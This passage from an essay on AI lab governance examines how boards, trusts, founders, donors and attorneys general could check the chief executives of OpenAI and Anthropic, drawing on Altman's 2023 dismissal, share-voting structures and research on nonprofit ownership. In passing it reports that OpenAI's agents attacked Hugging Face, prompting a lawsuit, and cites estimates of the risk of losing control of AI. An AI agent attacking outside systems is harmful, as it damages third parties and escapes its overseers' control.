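As part of the agreement for Altman's return, the new board commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also criticised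 the directors for acting quickly, without holding a full inquiry, warning important stakeholders or letting Altman respond.

Altman rejoined the board, and Taylor announced that the directors had full confidence in him. Altman said he had believed a director was harming OpenAI and should have handled the situation with more grace and care.

Fearon's distinction between punishing a leader and selecting a good one helps to explain what the review settled. Whether conduct requires removal is a question about punishment. A board choosing the best person for the years ahead does not need to prove misconduct, and directors who can't believe what their chief executive tells them have a good reason to want someone else. The lawyers' finding about discretion allows for dismissal on that ground. But the directors had publicly accused Altman of a lack of candour, which made the dismissal look like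 a punishment, so people expected them to produce evidence of an offence.

Altman may have supplied an argument for replacing him. In a call after his dismissal, the directors pressed him to acknowledge a pattern of deception. People on the call say he replied, "I can't change my personality," though Altman does not recall saying this. Taken literally, the remark would mean that punishing him was pointless and only a new leader could help, but it may be unfair to read so much into something said under such strain.

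The New Yorker article also raises doubts about the review. OpenAI never released a full report. Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing on the findings, but an unnamed person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors told the magazine that questions about the review could lead to another review. Zvi calls the investigation mostly fake because it focused narrowly on possible crimes. Taylor and Summers owed their seats to the agreement that brought Altman back, so a finding against him would have reopened the crisis they had joined the board to end. They may still have judged the evidence fairly.

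Reporting in 2026 revealed that Altman had once made a separate promise to Brockman and Sutskever to resign as chief executive if both of them thought it necessary. All three confirmed the pact to the New Yorker. According to the magazine, the promise was a condition of his getting the title, and the board was later alarmed that its chief executive had in effect appointed a shadow board. Altman disputes that description. Brockman said that Altman had offered the promise unprompted and for purely altruistic reasons. In November 2023 Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman while Brockman resigned in his support, so the two never jointly asked him to go, and nobody could have enforced the promise if they had.

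Fortune (2026) reports that former board members testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that Altman had misled them. Altman denied trying to deceive them. The jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026 without having to decide whether Altman's dismissal was justified.

OpenAI's directors now have a stronger legal basis for putting safety first. The certificate of incorporation that OpenAI Group adopted in October 2025 requires them to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' interests, on questions of safety and security, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*. But the directors in 2023 already had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman. They lost because the staff and Microsoft could take away most of what the board controlled, and the new certificate does not prevent them from doing so.

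### Who could dismiss Anthropic's chief executive

While OpenAI's board was losing control, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it couldn't, Time reports. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing its trust, thought it could, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. Israel's answer would reassure an investor who feared a sudden change of leader, but it would also give Dario Amodei less reason to believe he could lose his job.

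Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it designed the trust to help directors balance profit and public benefit at "key junctures", when the consequences of a decision would reach far beyond the company. The trustees cannot dismiss Amodei, the chief executive, themselves. They elect and remove four of the seven directors, and NDTV Profit points out that they have authority over him only through those directors. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, the share prospectus also explicitly denies the trustees authority over strategy and day-to-day management.

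A dismissal would therefore start with the board. If the other three directors supported Amodei, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote against him. If each had an 80 per cent chance of doing so after a serious breach, and they decided independently, the chance that all four would agree is 41 per cent. If the trust elected five of the seven directors, any four of those five votes would be enough, and the chance would be 74 per cent. thezvi also describes one of the trust's four seats as "trickier" than the rest, and the trust would have no majority without that vote.

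An empty seat has the same effect. In early October 2026, while Anthropic was still preparing its share sale, one of the four board seats the trust fills had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Six directors remained, three of them chosen by the trust. The chief executive normally breaks ties, unless he has a conflict of interest, as Amodei surely would in a vote on his own dismissal. But he wouldn't need to break a three-to-three tie, because it would leave him in the job. Trustees who want their threat believed should fill such vacancies quickly.

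If one of the trust's directors refused to act, the trustees could replace that director and try again. They would need to agree among themselves, and Lichtenberg reports that only four of the five trustee seats were filled in October. The delay would also give Amodei time to rally support, which OpenAI's directors had tried to prevent.

### What the founders could do in reply

Amodei could keep his board seat even if the board dismissed him. The co-founders control the other three board seats through the Founder LLC, which holds their special Class F share. That share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, and issuing more stock does not dilute it. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the share, according to Financial Express, so any four of the seven decide, as Protos points out. Amodei would need the support of only three of the other six. The directors who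 had dismissed him would then still serve alongside him and his sister Daniela, who chairs the board.

Dismissal would weaken him more if it also removed him from the LLC. The remaining six founders could then split three to three. Lichtenberg reports that when a majority of the founders cannot agree, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares, so ordinary investors would decide the outcome. A founder can give away 98 per cent of their shares and still keep their vote.

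The founders' share lapses only after the number of founders in the LLC has stayed below three for 90 days, so five of the seven would have to leave. Until then, the remaining founders keep control, and if only three were left, two of them could direct 50.1 per cent of the votes.

The founders may also be able to overrule the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described a "failsafe" under which a large enough majority of stockholders, set to grow over time, could amend the trust without the trustees' consent. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that this might leave the trustees with no real power, since Anthropic had not published the details.

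In October 2026, loops found no such override in the company's certificate of incorporation. Converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. loops inferred that any way of dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. After reading the prospectus later that month, thezvi concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. On the filing's cover, Anthropic tells investors only that employees' Class E shares vote on "certain limited matters".

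If thezvi is right, Anthropic has given its staff a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff improvised in 2023. Employees who think the trustees have made a mistake can vote against them without threatening to destroy the company, and a vote shows how many people object. But a trustee considering whether to act against Amodei has to expect the people closest to him to vote on the decision afterwards. Those colleagues chose to work for him, and the trustees would need to convince them of something that may be confidential.

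thezvi adds that the employees' shares expire when the founders' share does, and that the trust will then largely run Anthropic. The threat of dismissal is therefore weakest against the founders and should be stronger against their successors. KSL reports that once the founders' share expires, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which will slow any takeover of the board by outside shareholders. This gives the trustees more protection from investors, but too late to help if the most dangerous decisions arise while the founders are in charge.

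Even a dismissal that survived every vote might leave the company badly depleted. Anthropic's co-founders left OpenAI together in 2020, so a board would have to seriously consider that they might do the same again. Shareholders are a smaller danger to the directors. According to CNA, Anthropic says its directors are protected from liability if they make informed, disinterested decisions that weigh the interests of investors, the public benefit and the people the company affects.

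### Leaders who hold the votes

Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX each control the shareholder vote personally. The table compares four chief executives.

| Company | Who would vote on dismissal | What the chief executive could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Directors whom the Foundation appoints | Appeal to staff, investors and customers |
| Anthropic | The board, where the trust's four directors can form a majority | Keep his board seat if three other founders back him; seek an override with the founders and employees |
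| Meta | The board | Vote the directors out |
| SpaceX | The board | Vote the directors out |

Directors at Meta and SpaceX can advise and object, but they serve with the chief executive's permission, so a threat from them to dismiss him would hardly be believable. Meta's shareholders have also had little success in changing its course. Activists tried for years to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, and the company resisted. In August 2026, according to The Straits Times, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, but Zuckerberg kept his post.

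The Straits Times contrasts Musk's sole control with Anthropic's plan, which spreads power among seven people. This helps only if the seven sometimes disagree. Suppose that after a serious breach, each of Amodei's six co-founders has a 30 per cent chance of turning against him, and that four of them are enough to take away his board seat. If they judged independently, he would lose the seat about 7 per cent of the time. That is a small chance, but more than the 4 per cent needed in the opening example. If the six always judged alike, the chance would be 30 per cent. But they might all stay loyal because they are unwilling to embarrass a close colleague, and the chance would then be close to zero.

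Voting control also protects committed leaders. A law paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, described in Fortune, uses the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's as a warning to AI companies. Its owner, Unilever, had let an independent board guard the brand's social mission. Ben & Jerry's accuses Unilever of dismissing the brand's chief executive, David Stever, for supporting its political activism. Unilever has said that it tried to follow the agreed process. If the accusation is true, the board's authority did little to protect the mission without the right to protect the chief executive carrying it out. Anthropic's founders can cite this example to critics of their voting power, because a chief executive whom ordinary shareholders could remove might not dare to delay a profitable model.

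### Making the threat believable

A board can do most to strengthen its threat of dismissal before it has any reason to dismiss anyone. In the earlier example, raising the successor's chance of being committed from 40 to 60 per cent meant that an uncommitted leader could break the rules on 15 per cent of occasions instead of 35 per cent, without the directors having to dismiss anyone.

OpenAI's directors had no successor who would hold the post. Murati began trying to bring Altman back, and Shear had no following inside the company. Sutskever testified that the directors discussed merging with Anthropic and letting its leaders take over, which he opposed. A board could instead keep an up-to-date agreement with someone the staff respect who is willing to step in at short notice and serve for a year. The directors should choose this person themselves, because leaders tend to pick loyal deputies.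 But a leader who knows who would replace him may try to push that person out.

Employees are freer to judge a dismissal on its merits if their savings don't depend on who runs the company. A lab could promise to buy a limited number of shares from each employee, at the price before the announcement, whenever the board removes a chief executive. If Anthropic offered each of its 5,300 employees up to $1 million, it would pay at most $5.3 billion, about 4 per cent of the cash and short-term investments it held in June 2026. Some employees would take the money and leave. But nobody would need the chief executive reinstated in order to buy a house, as some at OpenAI may have felt they did.

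A public listing helps a little, because staff can sell their shares on the market once any restrictions on early sales end, instead of depending on a private sale that investors can call off. The price may already have fallen by then, though. A board can also ask large investors and suppliers to agree in their contracts not to recruit a whole team after a change of leader. The clause would have to be narrow, because American competition law limits agreements between companies not to hire each other's staff.

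The directors also need an explanation ready. OpenAI's staff had to decide whether to back a leader they knew when the board's explanation was one sentence about candour. A board that expects trouble can hire independent lawyers early, have them check the evidence with several witnesses, and decide which parts it can publish without exposing anyone, so that it can give staff a full account on the first day. Toner's examples became public six months after the staff had made their choice, though they might have changed few minds in November 2023, given the money at stake.

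Preparing this way takes time and involves more people, so the leader is more likely to hear of it. Suspending him on full pay while the lawyers investigate would give him a chance to answer. WilmerHale faulted OpenAI's directors for denying Altman that chance. A suspension also causes less alarm than a dismissal and is easier to reverse. The directors would have to keep control of the staff's main communication channels meanwhile, and a popular leader could still rally people from home.

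The board can restore some of the threat of punishment that is lost in Fearon's argument by writing a rule in advance. Directors who discover a hidden test will be tempted to look ahead and forgive. If the leader's contract provides for automatic suspension when an outside investigator confirms that he misled them about a test, he is punished unless they vote to forgive him. The board can also let the whole appointment expire every three years unless a majority renews it. A board split three to three would then lose its chief executive instead of keeping him. Ames could lose her job this way too, if half her directors had tired of her delays.

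## Who selects the boards, trustees and donors

An appointment that lapses unless the directors renew it gives them a great deal of power over Ames. A donor deciding whether to support the lab would want to know whether those directors care about safety any more than Boyd does, and the donor can't see that either. Followed through, this worry becomes an argument that oversight is pointless:

1. Nobody can see how much a lab's leader would give up for safety.
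2. Someone therefore has to oversee the leader.
3. Nobody can see how much the overseers would give up for safety either.
4. An overseer whose commitment is hidden is no safer than a leader whose commitment is hidden.
5. Appointing overseers therefore gains nothing, and appointing people to oversee the overseers only repeats the problem one level up.

The first three steps are hard to dispute, but the fourth doesn't follow from them, because people with the same character behave differently in different positions.

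### What makes an overseer different from a leader

Suppose a trustee is exactly as committed to safety as Boyd, who would give up at most $10 million for the six-month delay. Boyd releases the model because the delay would cost him $50 million. The trustee has no shares and didn't build the company. Blocking the release might lose him friendships and future board seats that he values at $1 million, so he blocks it.

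Even an overseer with some shares can have much less to lose than a founder. Financial Express lists 9,410 Anthropic shares for Reed Hastings, the company's lead independent director. At the offer price, a delay that cut the share price by 1 per cent would cost him less than $8,000, compared with about $200 million for a founder. Before the share sale, a charitable fund that Hastings set up expressed a non-binding interest in buying up to $300 million of stock. If it bought that much, the same fall would cost it $3 million, still below Boyd's limit.

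Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz addressed this regress for ordinary firms in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972). They asked who would monitor the person who monitors a team of workers, and proposed letting the monitor keep whatever profit remains after paying everyone else, since a monitor who slacks off would then lose their own money. A safety-minded donor can't copy this, because an overseer who keeps the profits has the same reason as Boyd to release the model. The donor needs overseers who gain little from the lab's success, but such people may also have little reason to work hard.

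David Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) suggests a way to keep trustees alert. In his model, the principal secretly asks a worker to slack off now and then, and rewards the monitor for reporting it. A donor could pay an auditor to plant a known fault in one of every ten safety reports that reach the trustees. A trustee who approves every report unread would miss the planted faults. The donor would have to trust the auditor only to plant the faults and count how many are caught, and a second auditor could repeat that work. Hidden motives do less damage when the task is narrower. A leader makes hundreds of hard judgements, a trustee may only have to choose a few directors, and the auditor's job is almost mechanical.

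Overseers can also help even if they are no better than the leader, just as requiring two chief executives to agree on a release is safer than leaving it to one. But that protection disappears if the leader picks an overseer who thinks as he does. The regress argument is therefore nearly right about labs whose leaders choose their own overseers.

A board that chooses its own successors avoids that danger, but an uncommitted minority can take it over. Suppose three of five trustees are committed, two are not, and all of them vote for candidates like themselves. When a committed trustee retires, the other four are evenly split. If the uncommitted pair gets its way once, their side has a majority and can fill every later vacancy with similar people. But a board that starts well may also stay good for decades. McDonnell and Rozenshtein mention letting AI safety organisations choose some directors,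 so that no single group controls every appointment.

### The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic chose the first members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The serving trustees appoint later members, much as a hospital's directors appoint new directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. When Anthropic announced one of the later appointments, it said the trustees choose new members "in consultation with Anthropic".

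Two of the first five trustees, Neil "Buddy" Shah and Kanika Bahl, ran global health charities. Jason Matheny ran RAND, a policy research institute, and Zach Robinson ran a charity in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money. Only the fifth, Paul Christiano, worked on technical AI safety. Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 to join the US government's AI safety institute.

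Shah now chairs the trust. Later trustees have come from law and foreign policy. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. In January, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who was a justice of California's Supreme Court before he became president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

The trustees had careers and reputations before Anthropic, so none depends on Dario Amodei for their standing. Most would struggle to judge a safety test, but their main job is to choose directors who can. A greater worry is that several of the first trustees moved in the same circles as each other and as Anthropic's early backers. If each of five trustees has a 20 per cent chance of misjudging a candidate for the board, a majority will be wrong about 6 per cent of the time when they judge independently, but 20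 per cent of the time when all five rely on the same friend's recommendation.

The consultation with Anthropic may be harmless, since trustees have good reason to ask a company which skills its board lacks. But if the trustees never appointed anyone the company disliked, Anthropic's leaders would in effect be choosing their own overseers. The trustees could reassure outsiders by reporting each year whether the company had objected to any candidates and whether the trustees had appointed them anyway.

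Anthropic gave trustees one-year terms when it set up the trust. Short terms let the trustees remove a colleague who does no work, but also one who keeps disagreeing with them.

### The OpenAI Foundation and its overlapping board

In May 2025 OpenAI dropped a plan that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the company. Bret Taylor, its chairman, said the company decided this after hearing from civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The law professor Jill Horwitz asked who would choose the company's directors and whether the board would be self-perpetuating, according to Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions*.

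Under the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (October 2025), the OpenAI Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors for as long as the Foundation holds a special class of stock, Class N. Bracy (2026) explains in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation can keep this power even if it sells all its ordinary shares. Bracy, a critic of the restructuring, wants the US financial regulator to look into the arrangement. The arrangement has one advantage for safety, since the Foundation could sell shares to reduce its financial loss from a delay without giving up control.

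Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company board they are supposed to oversee, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' website that graded OpenAI a year after the agreement. To remove a company director, the other two would need four of those nine to vote with them.

The law removes part of this conflict by requiring anyone who sits on both boards to consider only the mission on safety and security questions, whichever role they are acting in. But someone has to decide which questions count as safety. A director might treat a plan to halve the computing power for testing as a budget decision and weigh shareholders' interests in the usual way. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain regrets that the rule does not explicitly cover other areas where profit and mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

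The agreement requires directors who serve on both boards to take yearly training in their separate duties. Outside lawyers and the company's own compliance officer provide the training.

The Foundation also has a financial reason to hurry. Besides its stake in the company, it received a warrant that will bring it more shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years, which requires average growth of about 17 per cent a year. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could bias decisions about releasing models.

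Investors also have some say, because a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove company directors, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. When the Foundation held 26 per cent of the shares, a removal it opposed would have needed about nine in ten of the other votes. This protects the Foundation's choices well, but less so if it sells shares or OpenAI issues more.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee is a more promising check than the full board. It can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, and its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not allowed to sit on the company's board. On a committee of five, the two outsiders would need only one more vote for a majority. But the members are part-time and oversee a company with thousands of employees, so Not For Private Gain calls for them to have full-time staff and their own experts.

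### Paul Christiano's appointment

The agreement gave OpenAI a year to have a second director, besides Kolter, serve only on the Foundation's board. California's text requires a "current" director, which might have meant moving a serving one off the company's board. OpenAI appointed Christiano instead, on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* says this met the requirement but looks like a public relations move, because it came soon after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

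The OpenAI Foundation presents Christiano's appointment as strengthening its oversight. He also joined the safety committee, which the Foundation says governs safety practices across all of OpenAI, and he attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

OpenAI could have chosen a less critical director. On the day of his appointment, Christiano wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, but warned that these estimates were subjective. He also said that the committee's other members, the rest of the board and OpenAI's leaders were taking the problem seriously.

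Publishing his estimate makes him easier to judge. If he later supports a fast release, people can ask what new evidence changed his mind. His experience inside OpenAI and as one of Anthropic's first trustees also counts in his favour, but it suggests that labs consider few people for this work. If the same few people oversee rival labs, a mistaken belief they share could affect all of those labs.

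Critics and OpenAI could both be right about the appointment. A company can choose a committed director for good publicity, and he can still vote to stop a release. A better test of OpenAI's intentions would be whether it gives him staff, information and allies on the committee.

### The attorneys general

The attorneys general of California and Delaware oversee the Foundation's directors. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Voters elect both attorneys general, so the chain of oversight ends with people no lab appoints. Still, almost all of humanity lives outside the two states, and few voters choose an attorney general based on the candidates' views on AI.

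Under the October agreement, senior company staff must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's strategy committee must be available twice a year. The Foundation must also give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to weaken its right to appoint directors. That is enough time to go to court, but not to study a complicated deal from scratch.

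California Attorney General Rob Bonta said the concessions ensured that OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritise safety (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Labour and nonprofit groups had petitioned him that spring to stop the restructuring. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening the nonprofit, not selling it, and "doubling down on its work" (Engadget, *Labor and nonprofit coalition calls on California AG to stop OpenAI*). In a letter to Bonta that May, OpenAI (2025) said it was confident the facts showed that it was complying with its legal obligations and would continue to do so.

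Bonta's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack names both the company and the Foundation as defendants, which gives the Foundation's directors a reason of their own to ask what the company's managers knew. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. If that is true, the regular meetings did not give him the information he needed. The complaint also quotes Christiano's warning about loss of control, without naming him, as evidence of the danger.

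The wording of the mission matters to any such case. OpenAI said in its tax filing for 2023 that it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", but left out "safely" in its next filing, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. The agreement partly makes up for this by requiring the company to publish OpenAI's charter, which discusses safety, as the principles it will follow. A board that can reword its own purpose can make itself harder to hold to account, so it helps if an outsider keeps a copy of the original wording.

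### A board seat for $30 million

A donor can try to choose an overseer directly. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The grant-maker wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money.

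It also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Few boards know a candidate as well as Karnofsky knew Amodei, and a housemate can learn things about someone's character that an interview would not reveal. But it is hard to vote against a future brother-in-law, and disclosing that conflict of interest did not remove it.

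While Karnofsky held the board seat, OpenAI adopted its charter, which included a promise to stop competing with a safer project, and created its for-profit subsidiary. Outsiders cannot know whether he strengthened the charter or moderated the plans for the subsidiary. He left the board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board later that year and was one of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. The grant may therefore have helped safety-minded people keep a voice at OpenAI for six years, but without enough power to win the dispute over Altman.

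Open Philanthropy's money lost its influence much faster. The grant paid $10 million a year, roughly a third of what OpenAI spent in 2017. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, a hundred times the grant's yearly payment, so by then a threat to withhold the last instalment would hardly have mattered.

### What a donor keeps after paying

Elon Musk had more influence over OpenAI before he gave it money than after. In 2015 he encouraged the founders to announce $1 billion in commitments and offered to cover whatever others didn't provide, but OpenAI says he gave less than $45 million. In 2017 he could threaten to stop paying, and his co-founders had to take that seriously. Once the money was spent, he could only sue, and he lost in 2026.

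American donors usually have weak legal rights over gifts they have already made. In the 1980s the Carl J. Herzog Foundation gave the University of Bridgeport in Connecticut $250,000 for scholarships in medical fields. The university later closed its nursing school, and the foundation sued, claiming that the university had mixed the money with its general funds. In 1997 the state's highest court ruled that the foundation could not sue because it had not reserved that right when it made the gift, and that enforcement was up to the attorney general.

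A donor can therefore do most by writing conditions into the gift. An old method, the "gift over", sends the money to a second charity if the first breaks a condition. This gives the second charity a reason to watch the first and the right to claim the money. But a fixed sum soon becomes too small to matter at a fast-growing lab. If OpenAI had promised to pay another charity $30 million if it ever loosened its nonprofit's control, that payment would now be a tiny fraction of the company's value. A payment of 1 per cent of the company would be $12.5 billion at its latest valuation, but a lab with other funders could refuse to promise one.

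### Anthropic's early backers

Anthropic's first investors included people who were already worried about AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major funder of AI safety research, led its first funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Tallinn's policy is to invest in AI and spend the profits on making it safe. He argues that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have found other investors if he had refused. He may well be right, but if he was that easy to replace, he also had little power to set conditions. His policy also gives him more to spend on safety when the companies he worries about do well, as is true of the OpenAI Foundation.

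Anthropic's largest early investment came from Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and said he was getting rich in order to give his money away. He invested $500 million of FTX's money in 2022, and FTX collapsed that November. At his trial a year later, he testified that he had made mistakes but had not defrauded anyone. The jury convicted him of fraud, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison for a scheme that cost FTX's customers billions of dollars.

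Bankman-Fried would have passed several tests that a careful donor might set. He said he had given away about half his pay as a young trader, years before he was famous. FTX's charitable fund promised well over $100 million in its first year, but that was less than 1 per cent of his fortune at its height, and the fund won him the trust of people who cared about the same causes. The giving was also no sacrifice to the extent that the money belonged to other people.

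Reference checks with former colleagues might have exposed Sam Bankman-Fried, because they had seen how he behaved when no donor was watching. Time reported in 2023 that former colleagues at Alameda, his trading firm, had warned leaders of the effective altruism movement about him as early as 2018.

He may even have been sincere. He told the economist Tyler Cowen in a 2022 interview, with some caveats, that he would accept a bet with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying this one. Each bet raises the expected number of Earths by 2 per cent. But if he staked everything on each of ten bets in a row, the chance that anything would be left is about 0.12 per cent (0.51^10). A donor who screens only for altruism could easily choose someone like this. A lab's overseers also have to be honest and unwilling to gamble with other people's lives.

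Anthropic, like many others, misjudged Sam Bankman-Fried's character when it took his money, but it suffered little harm because his shares carried no votes and gave him no control over the company. FTX's administrators sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to help repay customers.

### Does legal form protect a mission?

A donor might rely on the organisation's legal form instead of finding better overseers. Henry Hansmann gave the classic argument in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). Someone who pays a charity to feed hungry people abroad can't see whether the food arrives. A company's owners could keep the money, but a nonprofit isn't allowed to pay out its profits, so its managers have less reason to cheat. Hansmann expected nonprofits to be common wherever buyers can't judge what they are paying for, and AI safety is a clear example.

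*Not-for-profit Entrepreneurs* (Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer, 2001) models this idea. A nonprofit's manager can enjoy a surplus only as perks, such as a larger office, which are worth less to the manager than cash. Suppose cutting quality saves $10 million and would trouble the manager's conscience as much as losing $5 million. An owner who keeps the whole saving cuts quality. If perks are worth only 30 cents on the dollar, a nonprofit manager would gain only $3 million and so leaves quality alone. But if the same cut saves $100 million, the perks are worth $30 million and the nonprofit manager makes it too. Nonprofit status therefore protects quality best when the saving from cutting it is small. It doesn't reduce the appeal of power and fame, which a nonprofit's leader can enjoy in full.

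Evidence from hospitals is discouraging. In 1990 California began paying extra to hospitals where poor patients made up more than a quarter of the total. Mark Duggan's *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (2000) compares how different kinds of hospital responded. Private nonprofit hospitals responded just as strongly as for-profit ones. Both drew profitable poor patients away from public hospitals and mostly used the money to build up their financial assets. Duggan found no improvement in poor patients' health. If the nonprofits had cared more about the poor, they should have reacted less to the new payments, or at least spent them on better care.

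Public hospitals hardly responded, because local governments took back the extra money by cutting the hospitals' subsidies. In this case, who kept the money mattered more than whether the hospital was a charity. Like the private nonprofits, the OpenAI Foundation stands to gain financially, because it benefits when OpenAI's shares rise.

Other evidence suggests that ownership can matter a great deal when it strengthens the profit motive. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2024), by Atul Gupta, Sabrina Howell and colleagues, examines American nursing homes bought by private equity firms, which typically buy companies with borrowed money and aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. Sicker patients might avoid or choose such homes, which would distort a simple comparison of death rates. The researchers therefore used how far patients lived from different homes, which affects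 where they go but should not otherwise affect their health. They found that nurse staffing fell under private equity ownership and that deaths among short-stay patients rose by about 11 per cent because of it. If 100 of every 1,000 patients would otherwise have died, that means 11 more deaths.

Most American nursing homes already belonged to for-profit companies, so this study compares owners under strong pressure to make money quickly with owners under less. It doesn't show that nonprofit homes are safer. Its comparison is closer to the choice a lab faces when it considers new investors, and the result supports taking patient ones. Nursing homes are also easier to study than AI labs, because deaths in them are common enough to count.

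### Foundations that own companies

Danish foundations that own companies are the nearest precedent for the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust. Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose's *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004) compared companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange and is part of the evidence that foundation-owned companies do about as well financially as others. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen and three colleagues found that foundation-owned companies borrowed less, survived longer and replaced their managers less often.

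This patience could help a lab that wants to delay a model. Keeping managers longer is less reassuring, since it could mean either that foundations choose well or that they are slow to dismiss people. The comparisons may also overstate the benefits of foundation ownership, because founders are more likely to leave a company to a foundation if the company is already successful and stable. These studies measured finances and survival, not how much harm the companies prevented.

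The Novo Nordisk Foundation recently showed how forceful such an owner can be. It controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, with about 28 per cent of the shares and 77 per cent of the votes. In 2025, after Novo Nordisk had lost ground to its rival Eli Lilly, the foundation decided that the company's board had reacted too slowly and wanted to replace much of it. The board preferred to add a few members and keep some continuity. In October the chairman and six other directors announced that they would leave, and just over three weeks later shareholders elected the foundation's candidates.

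The foundation succeeded where OpenAI's directors had failed two years earlier. It had replacements ready, and Novo Nordisk's scientists had no strong reason to leave with the departing directors. Lars Rebien Sørensen, the company's new chairman, already chaired the foundation, so the two boards now share a chairman, as OpenAI's do. Investors who disagreed could not outvote the foundation. But the foundation was trying to improve sales, which most shareholders also want. A foundation that replaced a lab's board for releasing a profitable model too early would have to act while the share price was rising, against the wishes of investors and perhaps of most of the staff.
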